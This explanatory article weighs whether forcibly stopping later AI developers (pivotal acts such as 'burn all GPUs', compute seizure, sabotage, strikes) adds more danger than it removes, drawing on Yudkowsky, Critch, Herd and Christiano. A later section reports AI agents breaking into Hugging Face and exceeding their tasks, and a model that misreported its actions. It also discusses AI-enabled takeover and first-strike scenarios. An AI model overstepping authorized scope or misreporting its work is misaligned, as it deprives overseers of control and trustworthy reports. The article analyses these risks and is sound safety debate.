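# Whether stopping later AI developers creates more danger than it removes

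## What it means to stop later AI developers

In AI safety, the problem of later developers is the worry that even if one group built a very powerful AI safely, the danger would remain because other groups would build their own. An AI is "very powerful" in this sense if its failure or misuse could kill a large part of humanity or leave humans unable to govern themselves. A *later developer* is any group that becomes able to build such a system after the first group has done so, such as a rival company, a government laboratory or a loose band of volunteers.

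Some writers think somebody must stop later AI developers, by force if persuasion fails. Others think trying to stop them is more likely to lead to catastrophe than letting them continue, because it could start a war or leave one group in charge of everyone else.

### Why one safe AI may not end the danger

If a powerful AI is safe, it is because of how its builders trained, tested and guarded it. That work does not make a competitor's AI safe if the competitor uses other methods or tests less, and a competitor that wants an AI for an attack has no reason to adopt those methods. The builders can publish their methods, but they cannot make anyone follow them.

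Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about AI, expects the problem to grow with time. In his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he pointed out that chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, so weaker and weaker actors become able to build a dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities about as broad as a human's. He roughly guessed that five more actors would be able to do so within two years of the first. If the big players all promised to hold back, he thought that would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide.

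The number of developers matters because each new attempt is another chance to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that every later developer has a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic failure and that the failures are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* developers fails is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 23 percent for five developers and 40 percent for ten. Real failures would not be independent, because developers who copy the same safety method will tend to succeed or fail together. If the first group's methods work and spread, the 5 percent should also fall.

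The *residual risk* is the chance of catastrophe from later developers if nobody forcibly stops them. It depends partly on the *offense-defense balance*, meaning how hard it is to attack successfully with a technology compared with defending against it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of measurements from a research institute that tracks AI progress, includes a small example from October 2026. GLM 5.3, an *open-weight* model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Open-weight means that the maker has published the model's numerical parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it, and the maker cannot take it back.

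### Who is near the frontier in late 2026

Four American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, have models at or near the frontier, the level of the most capable systems, and at least five Chinese companies (Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi) follow them. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models, scored Anthropic's best model at 58 on its composite index, OpenAI's at 57 and Google's at 50. By late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 stood at 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. A ranking based on user votes for 16 to 22 November, in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), instead put Google first and the best Chinese model 22nd. The followers are months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight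 Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, the gap was 177 days. Epoch AI estimated the open-weight lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and at six to seven months on hacking tasks in October 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese developers could fall about nine months behind as the United States tightens access to chips and American companies make it harder to train other models on their models' outputs.

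These figures compare products on tests. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the distance from a leader's best internal system to a public follower could be longer than 93 days. The lag also need not stay constant. A leader might reach *intelligence recursion*, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors, and a few months of much faster progress could then be worth years of the old kind. At the extreme it would hold a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to overpower all others. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe that outcome as a "strategic monopoly" on power and separate it from a lesser one, in which a state can subdue its adversaries but their nuclear weapons still deter it. (Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt formerly ran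 Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.)

### The "burn all GPUs" example

Yudkowsky uses the term *pivotal act* for a single large action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. People usually imagine doing this with a powerful AI. Until about 2021, researchers also used "pivotal" for disasters, but they now mostly use it for actions that help.

The example he usually gives, in the sixth point of *AGI Ruin*, is "burn all GPUs". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that developers use to train and run most large AI models. In the example, a powerful AI builds microscopic machines that find and destroy the world's GPUs. Without those chips, no rival could train a dangerous system, at least until somebody made new ones.

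Yudkowsky does not propose burning the GPUs, and writes that he can answer objections with "I don't actually advocate doing that". He calls the example "a mild overestimate for the rough power level" that the real task would need. The tiny machines would have to work everywhere on Earth among people, animals and infrastructure, and aligning an AI for that job (making it reliably do what its operators intend) would be needlessly difficult. Every pivotal act he knows of lies outside what public debate treats as acceptable, so he also wanted an example he could disown. He adds that he can disown this one only because it goes further than necessary. If burning the GPUs were the smallest act that sufficed, it would be the correct answer and he could not deny it.

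Yudkowsky does not propose actually shutting down every GPU in the world, but he maintains that stopping later developers takes something of nearly that power. He uses the example to test other people's plans for safe AI, asking whether the resulting system could do it. He thinks many plans fail this test because the system would be either too weak for the task or no longer easy to align. From this he argues that no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop later developers.

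Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, wants the world to reach the same safe outcome through a *pivotal process*, in which many actions by many people and institutions add up to the change that a single pivotal act would make. He objects to one company, person or AI system making that change alone.

A related term is *unilateral action*, meaning action by one company, state or small group without the consent of those it affects. A pivotal act can be unilateral, but a body that most governments had authorized could also carry one out with their consent. One state's export rules are unilateral but fall far short of a pivotal act.

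### Measures in order of force

Most measures against later developers target *compute*, the specialized chips and data centers used to train and run AI systems, because data centers are much easier to find than ideas.

The mildest measure is to refuse to sell chips. A company can do this by itself. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, told data center operators in November 2026 that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. A state can do it by law, and several states that make chips or the machines used to make them could do it together. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since 7 October 2022, and its record since then shows that such restrictions need a lot of upkeep. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the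 first rules after a year. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened them in January 2026 by having officials judge certain exports to China case by case instead of presuming refusal.

Chinese companies had found that they could rent chips they could not buy. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 therefore requires a license for chips going to any data center, anywhere, that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, and for shipments to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later begins renting them out in this way, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shortly before the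 rule, restricted Nvidia chips had still turned up in a data center that China Telecom used. The controls seem to slow some developers, such as Z.ai, which has reportedly postponed releases because it lacked chips. The controls do not limit later developers in the United States.

Another method is cyber sabotage, in which an attacker breaks into a developer's systems and covertly corrupts a training run, so that months of computation produce a poor model. States with strong intelligence services are the obvious candidates, though a company with a very capable AI might also manage it, in breach of most countries' laws. Hendrycks and colleagues propose *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), under which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. A single act of sabotage only delays a developer, which can find the intrusion, repair the damage and start again with better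 security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also doubts whether such attacks would halt the improvements in chips and algorithms that partly drive AI progress. A saboteur would therefore have to keep attacking as its targets became harder to breach.

Destroying hardware requires open violence, such as a missile strike on a data center, and for now only states can do it at scale. The damage is immediate and harder to repair than a corrupted training run. But chip factories would keep producing, so a single strike only delays developers, and a lasting stop requires further strikes or control of the factories. "Burn all GPUs" would also be only a delay unless something remained to destroy the replacements.

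A strike of this sort may amount to *preventive war*, which an attacker begins because it expects the enemy to be stronger later, whereas a *preemptive* attack answers an attack that the attacker believes is imminent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Such proposals respond to the *commitment problem*, which is that a side gaining strength cannot credibly promise not to use it later. The leaders of an AI project may sincerely mean no harm, but nothing can hold them or their successors to that once no one is strong enough to oppose them.

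Seizing the world's compute means taking control of the chips and leaving them working. A government can do this by law on its own territory, but doing it worldwide would require the consent of nearly every state that hosts large data centers, or a decisive advantage over those that refuse. The holder would then have to guard the chips, run or close the factories, and search for hidden stocks for as long as the policy lasted. Unlike destruction, seizure would leave one actor with more computing power than anyone has ever had, so it matters whether that actor holds *legitimate power*, which is power gained by accepted procedures, answerable to those it governs and open to removal.

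Strikes under an agreement use the same weapons as strikes without one, but the member states have consented to them in advance. Each member accepts limits on AI development, submits to inspection and agrees that the others may use force against it if it breaks the limits. A strike on a state that never signed is as unilateral as one made without an agreement. Force may never be necessary, but inspections must continue for as long as the limits do.

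Nobody has yet worked out the details of how states would stop later AI developers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists among its open questions what a "palatable and viable version" of states "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would look like. It also asks how to lengthen *breakout time*, the time a state would need to get from the agreed limits to a dangerous AI. States could lengthen it by dismantling data centers, chips or chip production. But if AI systems can already do AI research, breakout might be very quick even with little compute. States might then have to delete those systems, and inspectors would find the deletion hard to verify. Every agreement must also account for the *secret program*, AI development hidden from rivals and inspectors, whether or not it breaks an agreement.

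### The two risks to compare

An attempt to stop later AI developers makes the world safer only if it removes more danger than it adds. Let *r* be the residual risk if they proceed. An attempt to stop them removes some fraction *s* of that risk and adds a danger of its own, *h*, which includes war, abuse of power by whoever does the stopping, and failure of any AI they use to do it. The risk with the attempt is then roughly (1 − *s*)*r* + *h*, which is lower than *r* only if *s* × *r* is greater than *h*. If the residual risk were 10 percent and the attempt removed half of it, the attempt would have to add less than five percentage points of new danger to make the world safer.

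People often disagree about what belongs in each term. The residual risk *r* is lower than the risk of doing nothing, because it already accounts for laws, shared safety methods and defenses that involve no force. A measure that only delays later developers has a small *s* unless somebody uses the delay to make the next AI safer. The added danger *h* depends on who acts as well as what they do, so the same strike may have a different *h* if a coalition launches it rather than a lone state. A failed attempt removes none of *r* but still adds *h*.

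The word "catastrophe" also has to mean the same thing on both sides of the comparison. A war that killed 500 million people would leave survivors, unlike an AI that killed everyone. Someone who counts only extinction will therefore enter a much smaller *h* for that war than someone who counts any disaster on that scale.

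## The case for stopping them, by force if necessary

People who want somebody to stop later AI developers usually reason in five steps:

1. Soon after one group can build an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, other groups can too.
2. If one of them builds such a system and fails to align it, the system could kill everyone.
3. Any action mild enough to carry no danger of its own would leave those groups free to build.
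4. Governments will not stop them in time.
5. So the first group with a safe and powerful AI must use it to stop the rest.

Yudkowsky gives most of this argument in points 4 to 7 of *AGI Ruin*. Steps 1 to 4 are predictions, but step 5 is a recommendation, and someone who accepts all four predictions can still reject it if the attempt would add more danger than it removes.

### Others will catch up

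If Yudkowsky is right that several other groups will soon catch up with the first, the first group cannot protect the world just by keeping its own AI weak. He has called this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff. His example is a sponge, which is perfectly safe, but building one "does not prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later". (Facebook AI Research was the AI laboratory of the company now called Meta, and Yudkowsky thought its leaders disdained all talk of AGI safety.)

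Open-weight models lag only a short time behind the leading models, which supports the prediction for ordinary AI. But nobody has yet built the kind of system Yudkowsky means, and intelligence recursion might let a leader pull far ahead. The argument also works only if the lead is neither too short nor too long. If rivals are only weeks behind, the first group has almost no time to stop them, and if they are decades behind, it has no reason to rush into something dangerous.

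### One failure could kill everyone

Engineers usually learn by failing and trying again. If an AI able to kill everyone turns out to be misaligned, its builders get no second attempt, so they have to succeed on what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try". He thinks alignment is possible in principle and that researchers with unlimited retries would work it out within a hundred years. But he expects that a system that powerful, built with today's methods, would almost certainly kill everyone.

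He would therefore accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. This makes sense only if the alternative is much worse. If a forceful act would remove nine-tenths of the residual risk, someone who puts that risk at 95 percent should favor the act as long as it adds less than 85.5 percentage points of new risk. For someone who puts the residual risk at 10 percent, the limit is 9 points.

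Other writers about AI risk dispute that catastrophe is nearly certain. One common argument for near-certainty is that most of the goals an AI could end up with are incompatible with human survival, so AI will probably be bad for us. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* grants that this argument is not completely false but argues that it does not justify so much confidence. It suggests that developers could plausibly first build AI agents resembling the most trustworthy and competent people alive, and then direct those agents to solve the rest of the alignment problem.

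The argument also assumes that one group has already built a safe and powerful AI. If that group's methods spread, Yudkowsky's near-certainty would apply only to developers who could not get them or did not bother to use them. The risk then depends on how many such developers there are and whether people with safe AIs could defend against a dangerous one.

### Why Yudkowsky thinks nothing mild would work

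Many people have hoped for a *weak pivotal act*, one that an AI could carry out while still too weak to be dangerous. In point 7 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that none exists. He reasons that people cannot stop every other developer without a powerful AI, because some developers do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as those trying to stop them. A group would therefore need an AI that can do things its members could not work out themselves, and such an AI would no longer be weak enough to be safe for that reason alone.

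He contrasts burning all GPUs with having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter to improve public debate. He thinks the second would be "cool" but would not stop Facebook AI Research, or an open-source group a year later.

The AI's developers could not easily limit it to the one task either. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. An AI able to build microscopic machines that destroy chips could also build machines that kill people. The developers could not practice on the real task, because "you don't get 1000 failed tries at burning all GPUs" before other people notice. They would have to train the AI in safer conditions and hope that its good behavior carried over.

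Critch quotes and accepts the claim about weak pivotal acts in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, where he sets out his alternative. He takes the claim as a reason against pivotal acts by a single group.

Others have looked for less destructive pivotal acts. Rob, a commenter on the essay who had also written *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML*, suggested using AGI to build accurate simulations of human brains and then running thousands of very fast copies of the best thinkers. The copies could keep track of AI projects worldwide and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. This would destroy much less property than burning GPUs, but it is not a weak act, since it needs an AGI able to simulate human brains and somebody with the power to intervene in other people's projects.

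Yudkowsky suspects that plans often sound mild because their supporters leave out the details. As an example of a pivotal outcome, Critch imagined a much more secure internet, with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment apparently running a rogue AI. Commenting on Critch's essay, Yudkowsky asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are.

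The argument against weak acts is strong when one group acts alone against determined opponents, but less strong against many small measures that together reduce the danger. Another commenter complained that the concept of a pivotal act discourages people from considering, for instance, a process with an 80 percent chance of making 20 percent of AI developers a year take safety seriously. If the process worked and each year reached 20 percent of those still careless, 64 percent of developers would remain careless after two years and 33 percent after five. For Yudkowsky that is far too slow, because he expects a single careless developer to be enough to cause a catastrophe. But if each careless developer adds only a modest risk, the process would remove a lot of danger without force.

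### Whether governments would act first

In 2022 Yudkowsky expected pivotal acts to remain outside what public debate treats as acceptable. Rob, commenting on Critch's essay, was also pessimistic about institutions. He wrote that humanity is "very far off from thinking like a serious civilization" about AI and that its current course has a negligible chance of turning out well. He expects that once some group learns how to build AGI, an AGI will destroy the world within a few years unless a pivotal act or process is completed first. He also expects careful projects to be slower than careless ones. A plan that needs many institutions to agree would slow the careful projects further, and he fears that they would then run out of time or cut corners on safety.

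This prediction about politics is less certain than the claim that others will catch up. American export controls on chips show that governments can act against foreign developers, but not that they will stop their own. Yudkowsky himself has since supported an international treaty, which would make little sense if governments were certain to fail. Judging whether states could agree in time and catch cheats requires looking at how earlier arms agreements worked and how easily states could hide a secret program.

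It is also unclear whether the first group would try to stop later developers. A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a 2024 essay by Seth Herd, expects AI laboratories not to try to block others, because doing so is risky, probably illegal and generally none of their business. If the laboratories don't act, the decision falls to governments, which the argument assumes would be too slow.

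### Herd's version for slow progress

A pivotal act by microscopic machines requires an AI that becomes extremely capable very fast. Herd, who works on alignment, considers what happens if progress is slower and alignment mostly succeeds. He expects the first AGIs to follow the orders of whoever controls them, because that is probably easier to achieve than giving an AI good values of its own, and because the people in charge of AI projects like power.

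These AGIs could not make machines that melt GPUs. Their owners would have to use ordinary methods, such as hacking rival projects to sabotage them and then monitoring the world to prevent new ones. Herd thinks such an attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war. The owners also might not dare to try. A government would be more likely to try, but the risk of nuclear war would also be higher.

Without a pivotal act, he expects AGIs capable of *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself more capable, to spread to more and more owners. Sooner or later one owner tells an AGI to hide, build factories that copy themselves, improve itself and develop new weapons until it can win. The factories could be underground or, if necessary, far from Earth. Each owner knows that the others could do the same, and whoever strikes first probably wins.

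Herd compares this to a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, where each party does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. People who meet repeatedly can punish betrayal, but a winner who has taken over the world need not fear punishment. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how good each result is for one owner facing one rival.

| What the owner does | Rival holds back | Rival strikes |
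|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Strikes, and does not mind the deaths | 4 | 1 |
| Strikes, and minds the deaths | 2 | 1 |

An AGI owner who does not mind the deaths a strike would cause does better by striking, whatever the rival does. An owner who minds them prefers peace only if the chance that the rival will strike is below one half. Peace becomes less likely as more people own AGIs. If each rival independently had a 10 percent chance of striking, seven rivals would be enough to raise the chance of at least one strike above one half. A decent owner might then strike out of fear, but Herd thinks the worst owner is likely to strike first, because ethical people hesitate to risk mass destruction.

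Better alignment does not solve this problem, since an AI that reliably obeys its users will also obey a murderer. The philosopher Kirk-Giannini discusses a similar argument by Inchul Yum (2024), who thinks that aligning AI probably makes the world less safe overall because it makes powerful systems easier for malicious people to use. Giving models good values may not help much either. A commenter on Herd's essay points out that people can easily turn an open-source model like that into one that just follows orders.

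Herd also cites Eli Tyre, who reached a similar conclusion by listing the conditions under which a pivotal act is necessary. The conflict would have to end up being fought with a kind of weapon that favors either the attacker or the side with the smarter AI, and that somebody can develop and deploy cheaply or quietly. Tyre finds these conditions very plausible because of *adverse selection*. Even if defenders can stop most kinds of attack, an attacker will look for one they cannot stop, so the weapons that matter most are the ones that best suit an attacker.

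A commenter on Herd's essay objected that he cannot claim both that whoever strikes first wins and that a pivotal act is too difficult. A winning first strike would itself be a pivotal act, and if such acts are too difficult, the winner could not prevent new AIs from being built and displacing it. The reply, which Herd elaborated, was that the same capabilities make both a winning first strike and a pivotal act possible, but a successful act can still be bloody and dangerous. Good people may therefore put it off until it would be bloodier still, and the worst person may carry it out instead.

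This reply saves the argument but changes it. Herd's essay gave technical weakness as one reason the first AGI probably would not perform a pivotal act, but if first strikes do win, the main obstacle is that decent people are unwilling to make them. The objection also overlooks that a strike could cause a catastrophe without any lasting gain. Herd notes that it is easier to set off explosions by surprise than to stop them, so an attacker could start a nuclear war and still be unable to prevent a survivor from building another AI.

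Other commenters on the essay doubted that first strikes would win. One thought biotechnology comes closest to favoring attackers that strongly, but was much less convinced about other fields. Another expected every owner to have superhuman advice, including a warning if treating the situation as winner-take-all was likely to end in disaster. A third argued that more nuclear powers have meant more deterrence, because an aggressor faces everyone else.

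After the discussion, Herd concluded that the first group or groups to control AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act before self-improving AGI spreads, even if the attempt is risky. He thinks the world could survive with a handful of superhuman AIs controlled by a few governments, though not indefinitely. He hopes the first people to control a superhuman AGI will declare a worldwide ban on further development, share the benefits to win over other governments, and enforce the ban with as little force as possible.

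### Two senses of "safe"

Critics of pivotal acts often say that not attempting one is safer. In the comments on Critch's essay, Rob replied that "safer" can mean less likely to *cause* a bad outcome or less likely to *be followed by* one. His example was the US Food and Drug Administration, which he says banned COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic. The ban made harm from faulty tests less likely, but he thinks the lack of tests did much more harm.

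Defenders of pivotal acts want people to compare the total risk with and without the act. An AI project that refuses to stop others will not start a war or abuse a monopoly, so the added danger *h* is zero. But its refusal leaves the residual risk *r* unchanged, and if a later developer then kills everyone, the refusal has not made anyone safer.

The distinction is sound, but it does not follow that anyone should act. Using force can also lead to a worse outcome than restraint, and Critch thinks that even intending to use it adds danger, because the intention frightens rivals. Rob warns projects not to destroy the world by their own hands or to reason that "something must be done, and this is something". He wants people to analyze possible pivotal acts, with scenarios and probabilities, long before anyone has to decide in a hurry.

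He extends this argument to people who think a pivotal act is probably unnecessary. If there is even a 10 percent chance that humanity will need one, he thinks it is a mistake to treat everyone who discusses the idea as a villain, because that would leave humanity unprepared if the need arose. One critic in the discussion put the chance that a planned pivotal act will be the solution at 2 to 5 percent, and suggested that people who expect doom favor such acts because a less predictable outcome appeals to them more than a terrible one. Rob replied that he does not want a desperate gamble, and compared a pivotal act to a specific key for a specific lock.

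## The case that one-sided action is the greater danger

Critch accepts most of the predictions behind the case for force but rejects its conclusion. Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), published about two months before *AGI Ruin*, summarizes in three claims the argument he had heard from dozens of people. The first is that badly aligned AGI could cause human extinction. The second is that if the first group to build AGI makes a safe one but allows other projects to continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe one. The third is that the first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware.

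Critch agrees with the first claim. He also agrees with the second, except that he would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". If the world lets dangerous projects continue, the first group is not the only one that could stop them, so he denies that the third claim follows from the other two.

Critch expects a company to develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI. It can show them to influential, neutral outsiders who had not believed such things were possible, and those outsiders can help bring in rules. He thinks companies should contribute advice and infrastructure to regulation rather than leave it entirely to governments, but he denies that one company has to do all the work and make every judgment itself.

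The weak point is that the outsiders might not do anything. One commenter on the essay replied that "humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that telling a worried AI developer to leave the job to the United Nations is useless if the developer cannot make the United Nations care. This commenter attributed support for pivotal acts to much greater pessimism about institutions than Critch's, not to bad reasoning. Another commenter described a tradeoff between technical and political ability, in which a group with less of one needs more of the other. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and someone who already ruled the world would need no technology, but any realistic plan needs some of both.

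Events in 2026 partly support Critch's view. After a summer in which AI agents repeatedly misbehaved, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development. At the start of December, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before a model passed each set level of capability. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had presented proposals for legislation a few hours earlier. So leading developers are asking outsiders to help set the rules, much as Critch hoped. But OpenAI's proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would have. President Trump had said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon (2026) reported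 in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

### Harm from the intention alone

Critch thinks a company that plans a pivotal act does harm even if it never carries the act out. He counts an act as forcible if it violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. This includes hacking competitors to destroy their data and sending tiny robots to wreck their chips. It also includes flooding the media with AI-written campaigns to get competitors shut down by legal means, or showing them a powerful weapon and telling them to stop "or else".

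Such a company would need staff willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Critch predicts that they would find it hard to work in good faith with other institutions, which would then stop wanting to work with them. Trust inside the company would suffer too, because as the team grew and people left, new employees with ordinary opinions would look like possible traitors to the plan. If the team acquired a powerful technology, its members would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut them down or prepare a defense, and it would be hard to stop them from doing something rash.

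Rivals would probably find out that the company was willing to invade their property, since people change jobs and talk. They might fear for their lives if an attack on their hardware went wrong. They would also see themselves in a winner-takes-all contest over who controls the future and whose ideas about alignment get used. Critch expects both to make them more desperate and less careful. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he adds that the company's own chief executive should worry, because an employee who would break the law for the greater good might leave with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the executive.

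If Critch is right, the plan raises the residual risk. Suppose the risk is 10 percent without the plan, rivals frightened by the plan raise it to 12 percent, and acting would halve it. If the company gets the chance to act only one time in five, the average risk is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 6, or 10.8 percent, which is worse than having no plan. If it gets the chance half the time, the average falls to 9 percent, before counting any danger from the act itself. So the harm from the intention matters most for groups that are unlikely ever to be able to act, which is most groups.

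These are one man's predictions about how organizations behave. He gave no example of a laboratory that adopted such a plan and suffered for it, and said that the successful ones did not seem to hold this philosophy. But he had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought AGI laboratories should shut down other laboratories by force, and more who said things like "melt all the chip fabs" and then said they didn't mean it. He wanted the joking to stop too, because listeners who can't tell it is a joke may be frightened in the same way.

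### Whether the AI would keep to its task

Destroying other people's hardware is a threatening act, no matter who does it. Critch argues that having an AGI carry out the attack, or even recommend it, adds another danger, because the AGI could be deceptive or misaligned in ways its makers do not understand. In the argument for force, the first group to build AGI believes it can safely give the AGI instructions, but the group could be wrong.

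In 2026 several AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, did things their developer had not authorized. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Condon describes further incidents that OpenAI was reviewing in September, in which agents searching US government websites did more than they had been asked to do. In one, they posted freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. The agents do not appear to have disclosed anything secret, but OpenAI warned the agencies and paused training of its latest models.

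A few days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer holding back a model on safety grounds.

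OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which it released, is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. The tests on GPT-6.1 also worked, since the company found the problem and withheld the model. But GPT-6.1 did worse than the model before it, so a developer cannot assume that each new model will be more obedient than the last.

Both of the faults that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 would matter a great deal in a pivotal act. People who sent an AI to disable the world's chips would need it to stop at the chips. They would also need it to report truthfully what it had done, because they could not inspect every data center. Altman and Brockman say that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. Yudkowsky's argument against weak acts implies that a pivotal act requires an AI that can do things its operators could not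 have worked out, so the AI would probably be at least partly like the system Altman and Brockman describe.

The incidents are evidence against pivotal acts, but they also suggest that later developers could lose control of their systems, so they raise estimates of both the added danger *h* and the residual risk *r*. How much each increase matters depends on a person's starting estimates. If an act would remove nine-tenths of the residual risk, someone who puts that risk at 10 percent could accept at most 9 points of added danger. A 10 percent chance that the AI fails catastrophically during the act would by itself exceed that limit, though someone who puts the residual risk at 95 percent could still accept it. The act may also add less than the full 10 points, because a badly misaligned AI that powerful could be deadly even if its makers only asked it to do research.

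### Who should hold the means to shut AI down

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI leaking onto the internet or an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely. One example is electromagnetic pulse devices that people can deploy quickly over a wide area without nuclear weapons. He thinks disabling chips is much better than using explosives. For the reasons already given, however, he rejects the idea that the teams developing AGI should be the ones planning to build these weapons.

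A company that followed idea B would be judging the safety of its own competitors. A public body has no product to protect, though it may have national interests. Critch's essay does not specify which body should hold the weapons or who would declare an emergency. These are serious gaps, because using such weapons on an irresponsible nation would be an attack on that nation and could start a war. Whoever commanded them would also need to hold legitimate power, because illegitimate control of the weapons would itself be dangerous.

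Governments have so far taken up only a mild form of idea A. In August 2026 Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress, was promoting a bill that would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their own models. According to a news report on his office's website, the European Union gained powers that month to inspect models due for release there, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers. These measures could help with a company that is willing to switch off a misbehaving model, or that wants to sell in Europe. They would do little about a secret program or a model that had already escaped its owner's control.

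### Pivotal processes and the "AI immune system"

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch describes how the world might arrive at an "AI immune system" without a single group imposing it. The system would be a secure internet with pulse devices that shut down equipment running rogue AI. Several states and companies would each introduce a part of it, some by designing the devices and others by installing them in their own territory. Critch asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that the finished system would make the world safe, because he wants to discuss how it would come about.

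He thinks the process is safer because it changes the world piece by piece. He also thinks it is more practical, because nobody would keep raising the alarm that one laboratory was about to remake the world, and the laboratory would not have to hire people who think like "villains", a term from the researcher John Wentworth. He admits that coordinating so many institutions would be very difficult and does not claim that humanity will manage it.

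Yudkowsky replied that the example hides a "world global dictatorship". He asked how it would monitor every computer, whether the plan involved AI drones killing political leaders who resisted, who would control the drones, and whether the dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens. He argued that until Critch answered such questions, nobody could tell whether the proposal was less frightening than burning all GPUs.

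This is a good objection to the example. A system that can switch off any computer has to watch all of them, and it has that power no matter how many institutions helped build it. The objection is weaker against the general idea of a pivotal process. If each state ran the devices on its own territory under its own laws, no single government would rule the world. The difficulty is what the members would do about a state that refused to take part, which Critch's essay does not address.

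Two other commenters found problems that would remain even if every state agreed. One, with a career in hardware and software systems, thought that non-nuclear pulse weapons still rely on explosive warheads, so the "emitters" would in effect be missiles and a false alarm would launch one, perhaps into China or Russia. The other pointed out that nobody yet knows how to detect a rogue AI reliably. Depending on its sensitivity, a crude detector would either shut down nearly everything or miss the AI it was meant to catch. Accurate detectors would need constant updates for new AI systems, and a rogue AI could attack the people who wrote them. A single group that carried out a pivotal act would have the same trouble if it had to watch for new projects afterwards.

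### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, doubts that anyone needs to find a single decisive act. In June 2022 he answered Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a list of claims that he says he mostly gives without argument. He shares many of Yudkowsky's fears and thinks powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. Getting the world not to build it would take a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge of this size, and the response to COVID-19 made him less confident.

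He nevertheless calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided". Aligned AI systems can shorten the dangerous period by doing alignment research and by demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is. They can also use up the "free energy", or untaken opportunities, that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. For instance, if aligned systems have already fixed insecure software and put spare computing power to work, a dangerous newcomer has much less to seize. Together, these actions can greatly lower the risk even if none of them is decisive.

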